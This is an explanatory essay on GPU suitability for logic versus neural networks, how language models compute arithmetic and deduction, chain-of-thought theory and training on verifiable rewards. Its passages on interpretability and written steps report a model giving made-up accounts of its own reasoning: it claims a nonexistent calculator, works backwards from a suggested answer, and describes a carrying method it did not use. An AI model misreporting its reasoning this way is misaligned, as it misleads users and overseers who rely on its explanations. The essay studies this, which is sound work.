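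This doesn't affect which chip anyone should buy. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that even the faster version of OpenAI's algorithm is an exhaustive search on any problem with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. No computer could store a problem that large. Practical solvers still work by guessing and backtracking.

### Measurements on real hardware

*REASON* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study led from the Georgia Institute of Technology, measured how much of a GPU sits idle while running six AI systems that combine a neural network with logical or probabilistic reasoning. One was AlphaGeometry, which proves geometry theorems. Another translates questions into formal logic, and a third screens text for unsafe content. The test machine had an NVIDIA A6000 GPU and Intel CPUs.

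| | Matrix multiplication | Logic |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic units in use | 98.4% | 29.3% |
| Computing throughput, as a share of the maximum | 96.8% | 14.7% |
| Requests that found their data in the fastest cache | 88.5% | 37.0% |
| Main memory bandwidth in use | 39.8% | 70.3% |

The last two rows help explain the first two. A cache is a small, fast memory close to the arithmetic units. Matrix multiplication reuses numbers stored there, while logic repeatedly requires fetching different data from main memory.

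In AlphaGeometry, the symbolic part took 63.8% of the running time but did only 19.3% of the arithmetic. The neural part did the other 80.7% in 36.2% of the time, so each symbolic operation took about seven times as long as each neural one. That ratio probably exaggerates the symbolic part's inefficiency, because it counts only floating-point arithmetic (arithmetic on numbers with a fractional part), and a logic program mostly compares symbols and looks things up. In the other five systems, the non-neural part took between 34.8% and 63.9% of the time.

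Wan and colleagues also designed a small co-processor to sit beside a GPU and do this work. Its circuits form a tree. A guess travels from the root to the leaves, which check many clauses at once and send forced values or conflicts back up. In their worked example, the chip guesses a value for one variable, finds two forced values on clock cycle 5 and reaches a conflict on cycle 22. One cycle later, it abandons an unfinished memory request and discards the values queued for propagation, since they all depended on the failed guess.

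In the reported results, the design ran about 12 times as fast as the A6000 and 50 times as fast as the Orin NX, a low-power module for robots and similar devices. Software changes alone cut running time on the Orin NX by 13% to 22% across five tasks, and adding the new hardware brought the cut to about 98%.

However, nobody had built the chip. The group drew up a detailed physical layout, simulated the design cycle by cycle, and compared the results with measurements from real GPUs. The GPUs ran logic code that the group had written, so better code might narrow the gap. The simulated chip was only 1.6 times as fast as NVIDIA's A100, a data-centre GPU, although it was still 268 times as energy-efficient. GPUs seem to waste a lot of energy on this kind of work, but the twelvefold speedup depends heavily on which GPU is used for comparison.

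Earlier papers from the same group gave more extreme figures. *Towards Efficient Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) measured seven systems on an older GPU, the RTX 2080 Ti. The worst case was NVSA, which solves visual puzzles by working out the rule behind a grid of shapes. Its symbolic part took 92.1% of the running time but did only 19% of the arithmetic. The arithmetic units were 90.1% busy during matrix multiplication and less than 6% busy during symbolic work. *CogSys* (Wan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reported that the symbolic part took 87% of NVSA's running time, again for 19% of the arithmetic, and that another purpose-built design ran 4 to 96 times as fast as various GPUs.

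These papers don't provide three independent confirmations. The 2025 paper reprints the 2024 table of how busy the chip was, and the drop from 92% to 87% may reflect larger puzzles, since the 2024 paper found almost the same drop when the grid grew from 2 × 2 to 3 × 3. More importantly, the part of NVSA labeled symbolic reasoning is mostly arithmetic on long lists of numbers. It is slow because the numbers have to stream in from memory, and it involves little of the guessing and backtracking that a SAT solver does. The 2026 figures are less dramatic but are better evidence about logic.

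Susskind, Arden and colleagues, an independent group in Texas, had earlier also reported in *Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2021) that symbolic programs offer less scope for parallel work. One of the three systems they examined answered questions about videos with a symbolic program that ran on a single CPU thread, because each step generally needed the result of the step before. But wherever they could separate the neural and symbolic parts, the neural part took most of the time. The slowdown from logic therefore depends on how much of it a system does, which varies widely.

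### Logic that suits a GPU

Some kinds of deduction run well on GPUs. *Lobster* (Biberstein, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses GPUs to run Datalog, a language for deriving every fact that follows from a set of rules. One task is to decide whether a dashed line in a picture connects two dots. A neural network estimates which neighbouring squares are joined. A Datalog program then applies the rule that there is a path from x to y if they are joined, or if there is a path from x to some z that is joined to y. The GPU can apply this rule to all known paths at once, and repeat until no new paths appear. The procedure involves no guessing, so no step has to be undone. Across eight applications, Lobster was on average 5.3 times as fast as an earlier system that did its logic on a CPU.

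Guessing can work too, if each guess is independent. Nadel and colleagues' program runs thousands of separate searches at once and drops any that reaches a conflict. It produces many different test inputs for a circuit, and did so 83 to 1,571 times as fast as a leading CPU program, depending on the test. Dropping failed searches works when there are plenty of solutions to find, but it is much less useful for proving that there are none.

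Engineers at NVIDIA went further and turned SAT into matrix multiplication. Dai, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *TurboSAT*, use one matrix to list the clauses and another to list candidate solutions. Multiplying them gives the number of alternatives that each candidate makes true in each clause. For the dinner, two candidates would look like this:

| Clause | All three come | Only Bob comes |
|---|---|---|
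| Ann stays away, or Bob comes | 1 | 2 |
| Ann stays away, or Carol comes | 1 | 1 |
| Bob stays away, or Carol stays away | 0 | 1 |

A zero means the candidate breaks a clause, and a column without zeros is a solution. The GPU scores many candidates at once and then improves them in small steps, much as training adjusts a network's weights. When a candidate satisfies more than 99% of the clauses, the GPU passes the values with the highest confidence to CPU threads, which finish the search by guessing and backtracking as usual.

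At best, this method was 200 times as fast as a leading CPU-only solver on solvable problems from a 2024 competition, but it doesn't handle problems that have no solution. *GaloisSAT* (Kim, Portner and colleagues, 2026) divides the work in the same way, with a GPU stage followed by a conventional search on CPUs. So GPUs are bad at one long search in which each step depends on the last, but not at logic in general.

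### The cost of adding two numbers

Even a fully busy GPU may be doing wasteful work. A CPU adds 4,821,907,365 and 7,390,552,818 with one instruction, in well under a billionth of a second. A language model with 100 billion active parameters (weights it uses for every token) needs about 200 billion operations per token, because each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition. If the model writes up to three digits per token, the answer, 12,212,460,183, takes four tokens and about 800 billion operations, not counting the work of reading the question.

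The chip makes no mistakes in any of this, but the network produces the digits of the answer from patterns it learned in training, and these sometimes give the wrong answer. It would use the same 200 billion operations to produce the next word of a limerick. Like Moravec's person doing a sum by hand, the network uses far more machinery than the job needs.

The model can use a calculator program instead, which gives a reliable answer but doesn't save computation on a single addition. To call the calculator, the model has to write out both numbers, which takes at least eight tokens instead of four. Using a program does save computation on bigger jobs. For example, a model can write a short program to add up a million numbers in a file, and the CPU then does the additions with very little computation.

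### The hardware lottery

Neural networks may owe their success to how well GPUs suit them. Sara Hooker, a computer scientist then at Google, made this argument in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020). The title refers to cases where a research idea succeeds because it fits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. An idea that doesn't fit can look like a failure for decades.

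In the 1980s, the available hardware and programming languages favoured symbolic AI. Its main languages, Lisp and Prolog, handled logical expressions well, and companies sold computers designed to run Lisp. Neural networks needed huge numbers of multiplications, which the machines of the time did slowly. GPUs later shifted the advantage towards neural networks. In 2012, researchers at Google used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same job with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

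Hooker worries that chips made specially for neural networks now make it more expensive to try anything else. One example is the capsule network, a design for recognising objects in images. It is itself a neural network, but it uses some unusual operations that run poorly on chips built for ordinary matrix multiplication.

In Computer Architecture Today in October 2025, Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg of Google DeepMind restated the worry as a feedback loop. Chips run certain algorithms more efficiently, those algorithms become dominant, and companies then build chips that run them even better. Researchers learn to rewrite every problem as matrix multiplication, as the NVIDIA engineers did with SAT, but nobody has shown that every aspect of intelligence can be rewritten that way.

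They also describe the reply, which they associate with Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. His "bitter lesson" is that the methods that make the best use of growing computing power win in the end. On this view, neural networks "won fair and square" because they kept improving as people gave them more hardware, and luck had little to do with it.

The reply has much in its favour. Symbolic AI had decades of computers that suited it and still could not recognise a cat. The 2012 network did so on CPUs, which suited it poorly. GPUs made the approach affordable, but it already worked. The reply's weakness is that additional computing power has to come in some particular form. A method that depends on fast backtracking gains little from another ten thousand GPUs, so comparing methods on GPU clusters is not a neutral test of which is best.

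Whoever is right, the hardware lottery doesn't favour formal reasoning over perception. GPUs are poorly suited to both SAT solvers, which do formal reasoning, and capsule networks, which were designed for vision, but they run large conventional neural networks very well, whatever those networks have learned to do. The chips are therefore unlikely to be the reason if language models turn out to be better at proofs than at mental rotation.

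Proof assistants such as Lean, which check every step of a formal proof, still run mostly on CPUs, as do the test suites that check whether a program works. Checking a proof involves a lot of branching and scattered memory access, but it usually takes far less computation than searching for one, because the proof already lists the steps. When a language model writes a proof in Lean, GPUs generate the text, and a CPU then checks it against the rules of logic.

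## How language models calculate and deduce

GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, was poor at multiplication even though the GPUs that ran it multiplied almost perfectly. In OpenAI's tests, after seeing a few examples, it got almost all sums of two-digit numbers right, but only about 29% of two-digit products and under 10% of five-digit sums. Yet it could write short news articles that readers could barely tell from human ones. Symbolic AI had led people to expect a machine that calculated perfectly but wrote stiffly.

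Language models were still bad at arithmetic three years later. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) found that ChatGPT multiplied pairs of three-digit numbers correctly 55% of the time, and GPT-4 59%. They also trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became almost perfect at new problems of the sizes it was trained on but failed at larger ones, even when the training examples included the intermediate steps. They concluded that such models match parts of a problem to parts they have seen before instead of learning the general procedure.

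The best models no longer fail in these ways. In *Sketchpad*, Mohsenvand (2026) gave several models 220 problems on 31 October 2026 and counted only exact answers as correct.

| Model | Products of 2- to 20-digit numbers (120) | Sums of 10 to 100 digits (60) | Sums of 300 digits (20) | Sums of 1,000 digits (20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 120 | 60 | 18 | 19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 120 | 60 | 19 | 17 |
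| Gemini 4 Argon | 120 | 60 | 18 | 9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller model | 82 | 38 | 1 | 0 |

Most of Gemini's errors occurred because it reached its output limit. GPT-6.1 Sol's three wrong answers were complete and looked just like its right ones.

All four models could write out a chain of thought before answering, which makes a large difference to accuracy. According to *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025), GPT-5 got 97.8% of multiplication problems right with its reasoning setting at maximum and 14.2% with it at minimum. The higher setting let the network work through each problem at greater length, but didn't make the network itself better at multiplying.

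### Inside a forward pass

Nearly all language models are transformers, a type of neural network built as a stack of layers. In a forward pass, the network first turns each token into a long list of numbers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention copies information from earlier tokens to later ones. Units called neurons then respond to patterns in each list and change the list. After the last layer, the network turns the final token's list into a score for every possible next token. Nobody builds an adder like Shannon's into the network, so if it can add, it has learned to do so with these parts during training.

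*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), part of Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, describes how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The company's researchers looked for features, which are patterns of activity that stand for something recognisable, such as "a number ending in 9", and traced which features activate which others.

The model used two paths at once. One estimated the size of the answer. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 led to a feature for "the sum is near 92". The other path found the last digit. A number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activated a feature that works like an entry in an addition table, which led to "the sum ends in 5". 95 is much closer to 92 than any other number ending in 5, so it got the highest score.

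Neither path carries a 1. But when the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Schools teach this method, and the model's training text describes it. The researchers found the model using the same paths as before, and found no sign of the school method.

The feature for 6 and 9 was also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In a table of astronomical observations, it helped predict that a measurement starting at minute 6 and lasting about 39 minutes would end at minute 45. In a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helped predict the year, since 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. The model has therefore learned a small piece of addition that it can use in many contexts, rather than simply memorising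 that 36 + 59 = 95.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, examined arithmetic neuron by neuron, mainly in the model Llama 3 8B. Their running example is 226 − 68. One neuron becomes active when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the score of numbers in that range. Others respond to different patterns, such as one of the two numbers being in a certain range. Each adds a little to the score of 158, and together they give it the highest score. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the later layers were enough to get the right answers. The group could classify 91% of the most important neurons as rules of thumb of this sort, and called the whole mechanism a "bag of heuristics". These heuristics produce the answer itself, whereas those in Newell and Simon's Logic Theorist chose between exact steps.

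A competing description makes the network sound more mathematical. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, from Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, reports that the closely related Llama 3.1 8B represents a number by its remainders when divided by numbers such as 2, 5 and 10. For 17, these are 1, 2 and 7. To add 6 and 8, the model adds each pair of remainders and gets 0, 4 and 4, the remainders for 14. It uses the same method to find the month six months after August. It treats August as 8, gets 14 and converts that to February. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), the research paper behind Goodfire's article, traces the additions for numbers, months, weekdays and hours to the same 28 neurons.

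Arithmetic with remainders is a legitimate technique that some engineers have built circuits around because it avoids carrying. The two descriptions conflict less than their names suggest, since a neuron that reacts to a particular remainder is itself a narrow rule of thumb. The mechanism is unreliable. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that Llama answers the month questions perfectly when the sum is 12 or less, but gets only 36.3% right over all sums up to 96.

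Models' mistakes in arithmetic look like those of someone estimating. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) tested small models on 16,991 multiplication problems, with no room for working. Qwen3.5-2B got 56.4% right, and its wrong answers were off by 1.1% on average, whereas a person who slips up in long multiplication can easily be out by a factor of ten. When the model got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit still matched the correct one in being odd or even 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% by chance. Models from other families didn't show this odd-even pattern, so it may be a quirk of Qwen's training.

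In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked leading models from 2025 to add numbers of up to 100 digits and write only the answer. Most errors came from misaligning the digits of the two numbers, or from getting a carry wrong where a column added up to 9 or 10. GPT-5 did better when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three. Its tokenizer splits long numbers into three-digit tokens from the left, so other lengths leave a shorter token at the end.

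A forward pass therefore adds numbers much as von Neumann thought the brain computes, approximately and in a few sequential steps, with many operations running in parallel.

### The limits of a single pass

A model with 32 layers uses all 32 whether the question is 2 + 2 or who committed the murder in a detective story. Šír points out in *A Computational Perspective on Neural-Symbolic Integration* that this fixed amount of computation is wasteful for easy inputs and will always be too little for some hard ones. A SAT solver, by contrast, keeps guessing and backtracking until it finds a solution or proves that none exists.

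Computer scientists make this limit precise with a class of problems called TC⁰. A problem belongs to TC⁰ if circuits with the following properties can solve it:

- The gates compute "and", "or", "not" and "majority", which asks whether more than half of the inputs are 1. Each gate can have any number of inputs.
- The number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the problem.
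- The number of layers stays the same, however long the problem is.

These circuits can be very wide but must be shallow. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in TC⁰, as long as the number of digits in its numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the input's length. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a survey, finds that essentially all known results about transformers without written steps support the same conclusion.

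TC⁰ includes long multiplication, so the theory doesn't explain why GPT-4 was bad at multiplying three-digit numbers. TC⁰ probably lacks certain problems where every step depends on the one before. One example is tracking objects hidden under cups while someone swaps the cups' contents, such as five objects under five cups with four swaps.

| | Cup 1 | Cup 2 | Cup 3 | Cup 4 | Cup 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
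| Start | coin | key | ring | die | button |
| Swap 1 and 2 | key | coin | ring | die | button |
| Swap 2 and 5 | key | button | ring | die | coin |
| Swap 1 and 3 | ring | button | key | die | coin |
| Swap 4 and 5 | ring | button | key | coin | die |

The coin ends up under cup 4. A model that has to answer immediately has only the starting line and the four instructions to work from, and must work out the rest within its layers. If it follows one swap per layer, it can't finish a list with more swaps than it has layers.

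Combining the swaps in pairs takes fewer rounds. The first two swaps make one rearrangement and the last two make another, and combining those gives the result in two rounds instead of four. A thousand swaps take ten rounds, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. *T²MLR* (2026) describes this as the shallowest known solution that transformers can learn. But the number of rounds still grows with the length of the list, while the number of layers stays fixed.

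Mathematicians know shortcuts for three or four cups that need only a fixed number of layers, but nobody has found one for five. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) explains that a shortcut for five would mean that TC⁰ equals another class, NC¹, which most experts doubt. Nobody has proved that the two classes differ, and the Exponential Time Hypothesis was also a standard assumption until October 2026.

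*Olmo Hybrid* (2026) gives more practical examples, such as tracking a chess position from a list of moves, or the variables in a computer program. The theorem is about inputs of unlimited length, so it usually doesn't explain why a model loses track in one of these tasks. If each round of pairing takes one layer, 60 layers are enough for 2⁶⁰ swaps, or about a billion billion, so a model that loses track after fifty swaps has failed to learn the pairing method.

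*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) supports this reading. It tests models on programs that change the values of variables. The leading Gemini, Claude and GPT models did well when the programs only set variables to new values. When the programs updated a variable using its own value, as in "add 5 to x", or swapped the values of two variables, the models got much worse as the programs grew longer. On the hardest problems, they scored close to zero. Shallow circuits can handle programs of the "add 5 to x" type, so the theorem can't explain why the models failed on them.

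Models often avoid the difficulty. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) notes that a transformer can look back over everything it has read, which often turns a tracking problem into a search. If a novel says on page 200 that the coin is in the drawer, the model doesn't need to follow the coin through the first 199 pages.

### What written steps add

If the model can write, it can produce the table above one row at a time. Each new row depends only on the row before it and one instruction, so it takes little computation. A thousand swaps require a thousand rows, but the last row is no harder to compute than the first. The text serves as memory and carries results from the end of one forward pass to the start of the next. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) trains models on written steps of this kind, with five objects and the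 full arrangement after every swap.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how much computational power a transformer gains from a given number of written steps.

| Written steps for an input of n tokens | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most slightly more |
| About n | Any problem that needs only a fixed amount of memory, including the cups |
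| Up to some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³ | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. Solving a set of linear equations and finding the shortest route on a map can both be done in polynomial time. Computer scientists often treat polynomial time as a rough definition of what is feasible, so the result in the last row is a strong one.

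In the proof, the transformer imitates a Turing machine, Alan Turing's idealised computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each token the transformer writes records one move of the machine, including the symbol it wrote and the direction it went. The transformer reads the current square of the tape by using attention to look up what the machine wrote the last time it was there. It doesn't need to store the tape separately, because the text already contains the tape's whole history.

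The proof uses an idealised form of attention and a slightly modified transformer. It shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. For an input of 1,000 tokens, n³ steps would require a billion forward passes, and Merrill and Sabharwal concede that running a large model that many times is probably impractical.

A model that can do long calculations must also do them reliably. If it adds thousand-digit numbers correctly 19 times out of 20, it makes roughly one mistake in every 20,000 columns, assuming mistakes are independent. That error rate would be excellent for a person but very poor for a calculator. More testing can't fully remove the doubt. Mohsenvand proved that for any finite set of tests, there is a possible model that rereads its earlier steps and passes them all, yet fails on a longer problem.

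Mohsenvand's Sketchpad uses a very small model that sees three cells of a sheet at a time and writes down the result of one step. Because the model cannot reread, Mohsenvand could guarantee correct answers by checking every combination of cells it might see. For addition, the cells hold a carry and two digits. The carry is either 1 or blank and each digit has eleven possibilities, counting blank, so there are only 2 × 11 × 11 = 242 cases. A model that gets all of them right can add numbers of any length. With special training, the model passed all 2,446 cases needed for addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and square roots, and then solved all 220 problems in the comparison.

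This shows that a neural network can calculate exactly, but the method is very restrictive. An ordinary program moves the model from cell to cell, and the network does little more than look up entries in a table. The model had to be specially trained for this; before training, it got only 12 of the 2,446 cases right. The training made it slightly worse at school word problems, where a later version that could also hold a conversation scored 5.8 percentage points below the original model.

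### Are written steps reasoning?

In June 2025, researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on puzzles they could make steadily harder. One was the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so ten disks take 1,023 moves and fifteen take 32,767. The models solved small puzzles, but the paper reported "complete accuracy collapse" on larger ones. Giving the models the procedure to follow didn't help.

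Critics quickly objected to the test. Alex Lawsen, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, pointed out that the full list of moves for a large puzzle was longer than the models could output. When he asked instead for a short program that would print the moves, they could write one. Some of the other puzzles, about ferrying people across a river, had no solution, and the Apple researchers had marked the models as failing them.

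The point about impossible puzzles is clearly right, but the point about length is weaker. At roughly ten tokens per move, fifteen disks would take over 300,000 tokens, more than the models had room for. But they were already failing at around ten disks, which would take only about 10,000 tokens. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI called the Apple results "wrong". He blamed a quirk in how companies had trained those models, and said that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have it. A quirk of training could explain the collapse without making the measurements wrong. Either way, a failure on long puzzles in 2025 is weak evidence about models that have since solved famous problems in mathematics.

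Other experiments raise a more lasting question, which is whether the written steps have much to do with the answer. Quanta Magazine describes several of them:

- Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University replaced correct steps with wrong or irrelevant ones. This did not make a model worse at a formal reasoning task.
- A group at New York University, which included Merrill, found that rows of dots could sometimes work as well as readable steps.
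- Researchers at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, found that between 30% and 60% of the steps had very little effect on the answers to mathematics questions. Models did almost as well with half of the steps removed.

Kambhampati compares the written steps to mumbling to yourself to jog your memory. He thinks models mostly retrieve something close to what they saw in training, and that the steps make the right retrieval more likely, whatever they appear to mean. Bubeck thinks the model "is reasoning like a human would".

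The dots fit the theory about written steps, although they seem to contradict it. Every dot is the same, so a row of dots can't record where the coin is after the third swap. Dots give the network more positions at which to compute in parallel, which makes it wider but no deeper. They should therefore help with problems that a shallow circuit can solve, but not with a long chain of dependent steps. The finding about unnecessary steps is also weaker evidence against the theory than it seems, because many of the lines on a mathematician's scrap paper are repetition or false starts, and deleting them wouldn't change the result.

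A bigger problem is that a model's written steps can misreport how it got its answer. The Anthropic study in the Transformer Circuits Thread compared three cases. When the model needed the square root of 0.64, it wrote that it would take the square root of 64, and its internal activity showed that it did. When it needed the cosine of 23,423, it wrote that it had used a calculator, although it didn't have one, and it appeared to be guessing. In the third case, the researchers suggested an answer of 4 to a problem that involved multiplying the same cosine by 5. The model worked backwards from 4 and reported a cosine of 0.8.

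So written steps can help produce a model's answer, but they can also be made up, and a reader often can't tell which. How much this matters depends on whether anyone can check the result. A valid proof is valid even if heuristics produced every line of it. Outside formal subjects, people are more likely to rely on the explanation itself. If a model recommends an operation and gives reasons that played no part in the recommendation, a doctor who finds those reasons convincing has learned very little from them.

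### Borrowed exactness

A model hands a calculation to another program by writing a request in a set format, such as a line of code. The surrounding software stops the model, runs the code and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. Bie and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro was much better at long sums when it could run code, because it usually wrote a short script to do them. It still occasionally made mistakes, because it either didn't use the tool or copied the result incorrectly.

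The same approach works for deduction. *X-RAY* (Gao, Cai and colleagues, 2026) asks how many positive whole numbers below 1,000 are divisible by 3 and contain only digits that are prime. A language model translates this into conditions for Z3, a solver that handles numbers as well as true and false. Each number must be below 1,000, use only the digits 2, 3, 5 and 7, and leave no remainder when divided by 3. There are 28 such numbers. But if the model mistakenly includes 1 among the primes, the solver will still apply the conditions correctly and find 51.

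The solver guarantees only that the answer follows from the conditions it is given, so a mistake in translating the problem into those conditions can still lead to a wrong answer. In Mohsenvand's tests, the conversational version of Sketchpad wrote the wrong calculation for about 7% of word problems, even though it would have carried out the right one perfectly.

Putting a problem in formal terms can still prevent mistakes. Gao and colleagues gave GPT-5 a physics problem in which a moving ice puck hits a stationary one and bounces back at the same speed. GPT-5 wrote a long chain of reasoning and correctly found that the first puck received an impulse of −4.146 newton-seconds. The second puck must receive the same impulse in the opposite direction, but GPT-5 answered with half that amount. When the group turned the solution into code and asked the older GPT-4o about one line at a time, even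 that model got every line right.

None of this makes formal reasoning natural to the network. In a single pass, it makes estimates and combines rules of thumb. When it writes out the steps, it can follow a procedure, though it sometimes makes mistakes. When it uses a calculator or a solver, that program does the exact work, just as it does when a person uses one. The network recognises what kind of problem it has, puts it into the right form and decides what to do with the result, which takes something closer to judgement than to logic.

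In one sense, the old belief is still true of the system as a whole, meaning the model together with its tools. Calculators, solvers and programming languages take text as input and return text, so a language model can use them without seeing or handling anything, and their answers to the problem it gives them are almost never wrong. Formal reasoning is the area where decades of earlier computing have produced such tools. A model judging whether a patient is about to get worse can call a program to average the heart rate, but no program can calculate exactly how concerning the patient's condition is.

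## Training on answers that a machine can check

Exact programs also help language models during training. A verifier is a procedure that automatically decides whether an answer is right, such as a calculator, a suite of tests for a computer program, or a proof assistant like Lean. It can mark millions of practice attempts without human help, and researchers call training on those marks reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR). RLVR is probably a large part of why models that once made mistakes in three-digit multiplication can now prove new theorems.

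### Eight attempts at one problem

Suppose the model is practising on a competition problem whose answer is 204. One round of training has four steps:

1. The model writes several attempts at the problem, say eight. The software picks each token partly at random, so the attempts differ.
2. The verifier gives each attempt a reward of 1 if its final answer is 204, and 0 otherwise.
3. The software compares each reward with the group's average.
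4. It adjusts the weights so that the tokens in above-average attempts become more likely and those in below-average attempts become less likely.

A common way to do the third step is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, give the formula for the advantage of attempt i in a group of G attempts, where r is the reward:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

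If two of the eight attempts are right, the mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. The standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are, is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each right attempt therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25)/0.433, or about −0.58.

| Right attempts out of 8 | Advantage of each right attempt | Advantage of each wrong attempt |
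|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

Training strongly reinforces a rare success. But if all eight attempts fail, or all eight succeed, every reward equals the average, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem. (The standard deviation is also zero then, so programmers usually add a tiny number to it to avoid dividing by zero.) Training therefore needs problems that the model solves some of the time. If it solves a problem 1% of the time, all eight attempts will fail in about 92% of groups.

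Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so a correct answer reached by luck reinforces the bad steps that led to it. This is a limited problem because, over many attempts, bad steps usually lead to wrong answers. The full method also restricts how much the model can change in one update and how far it can drift from a reference copy. An older method, PPO, needed a second network of about the same size to estimate how well an attempt was going. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves a lot of memory and computation.

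### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The Chinese company DeepSeek gave the best-known public demonstration of RLVR in January 2025. OpenAI had released a reasoning model, o1, four months earlier, but kept most of the details private. DeepSeek published its method, and the paper by Guo and colleagues appeared in *Nature* in September 2025.

Guo and colleagues started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model fresh from pretraining. They skipped the training on worked examples that normally comes before reinforcement learning, because they suspected that human examples would limit what the model could discover. They asked the model only to write out its reasoning and then its answer, and rewarded it for being right and for using the requested format. At each training step the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 steps.

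The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, improved its single-attempt accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common answer from 16 attempts gave 86.7%. Both final scores are well above the average for human contestants. The model's answers also grew longer without anyone asking for this, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. In one attempt, it wrote "Wait, wait" partway through a derivation and started again.

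The model's reasoning built on its pretraining text, which contained a lot of mathematics and code, and some web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues credit this text with enabling the model to produce plausible solutions for the later training to select from.

Other companies soon adopted the approach. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote in December 2025 that RLVR had become the "de facto new major stage" of training that year (quoted in Willison, 2025). *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro got every question right on the 2025 AIME. AI systems have since moved on to open problems.

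R1-Zero was much weaker outside the subjects it was trained on. It mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning and was poor at writing. DeepSeek therefore built a second model, R1, from the same base. Its training added examples of good answers and a reward model, which is a neural network trained to predict which output people would prefer.

| Test | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 79.8% |
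| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science questions | 75.8% | 71.5% |
| IFEval, following instructions | 46.6% | 83.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, in which an AI judge compares two models' answers | 24.7% | 87.6% |

Some of the last gain may come from learning to write answers that AI judges prefer, since an AI model also chose the preferred answers DeepSeek used to train the reward model. Still, R1-Zero and R1 have very different capability profiles despite sharing a design and a pretraining run. The difference comes from their later training, and nothing about computers makes R1-Zero's profile the natural one.

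### Karpathy's verifiability thesis

In November 2025, Karpathy proposed a general rule that older software "easily automates what you can specify", while trained networks easily automate "what you can verify", as the technology publisher O'Reilly quotes him. Training a neural network requires only a way to score its results, so nobody has to spell out what the computer should do, as they would for an ordinary program.

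He thinks that a network can become extremely good at a task if it can practise it. Willison (2025) also reproduces his three conditions for practice:

- The task is resettable, so the model can start a new attempt.
- It is efficient, so the model can make a lot of attempts.
- It is rewardable, so an automatic process can score each attempt.

A programming puzzle meets all three conditions. The nurse's hunch about a patient doesn't meet any of them well, since nobody can return the patient to Monday morning and try again, and scoring each hunch is slow and unreliable. For tasks like this, according to a copy of Karpathy's post on xskill, developers have to hope that skills carry over from other tasks, or fall back on imitation.

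Karpathy's rule and the old belief that machines are naturally suited to formal reasoning both imply that AI systems should do well at mathematics and programming, so the two are easy to confuse. But they rest on different reasons and lead to different predictions about other tasks.

| | A program can cheaply check the answer | No program can cheaply check the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Formal** | Contest problems with numerical answers; short programs with tests | Informal proofs; designing a large program that will be easy to maintain |
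| **Not formal** | Working out where someone took a photograph; predicting a protein's shape | Judging whether a patient is about to get worse |

If formal reasoning is the natural strength of AI systems, they should be good at everything in the top row, whereas if their strength comes from training on answers that a machine can check, they should be good at everything in the left-hand column.

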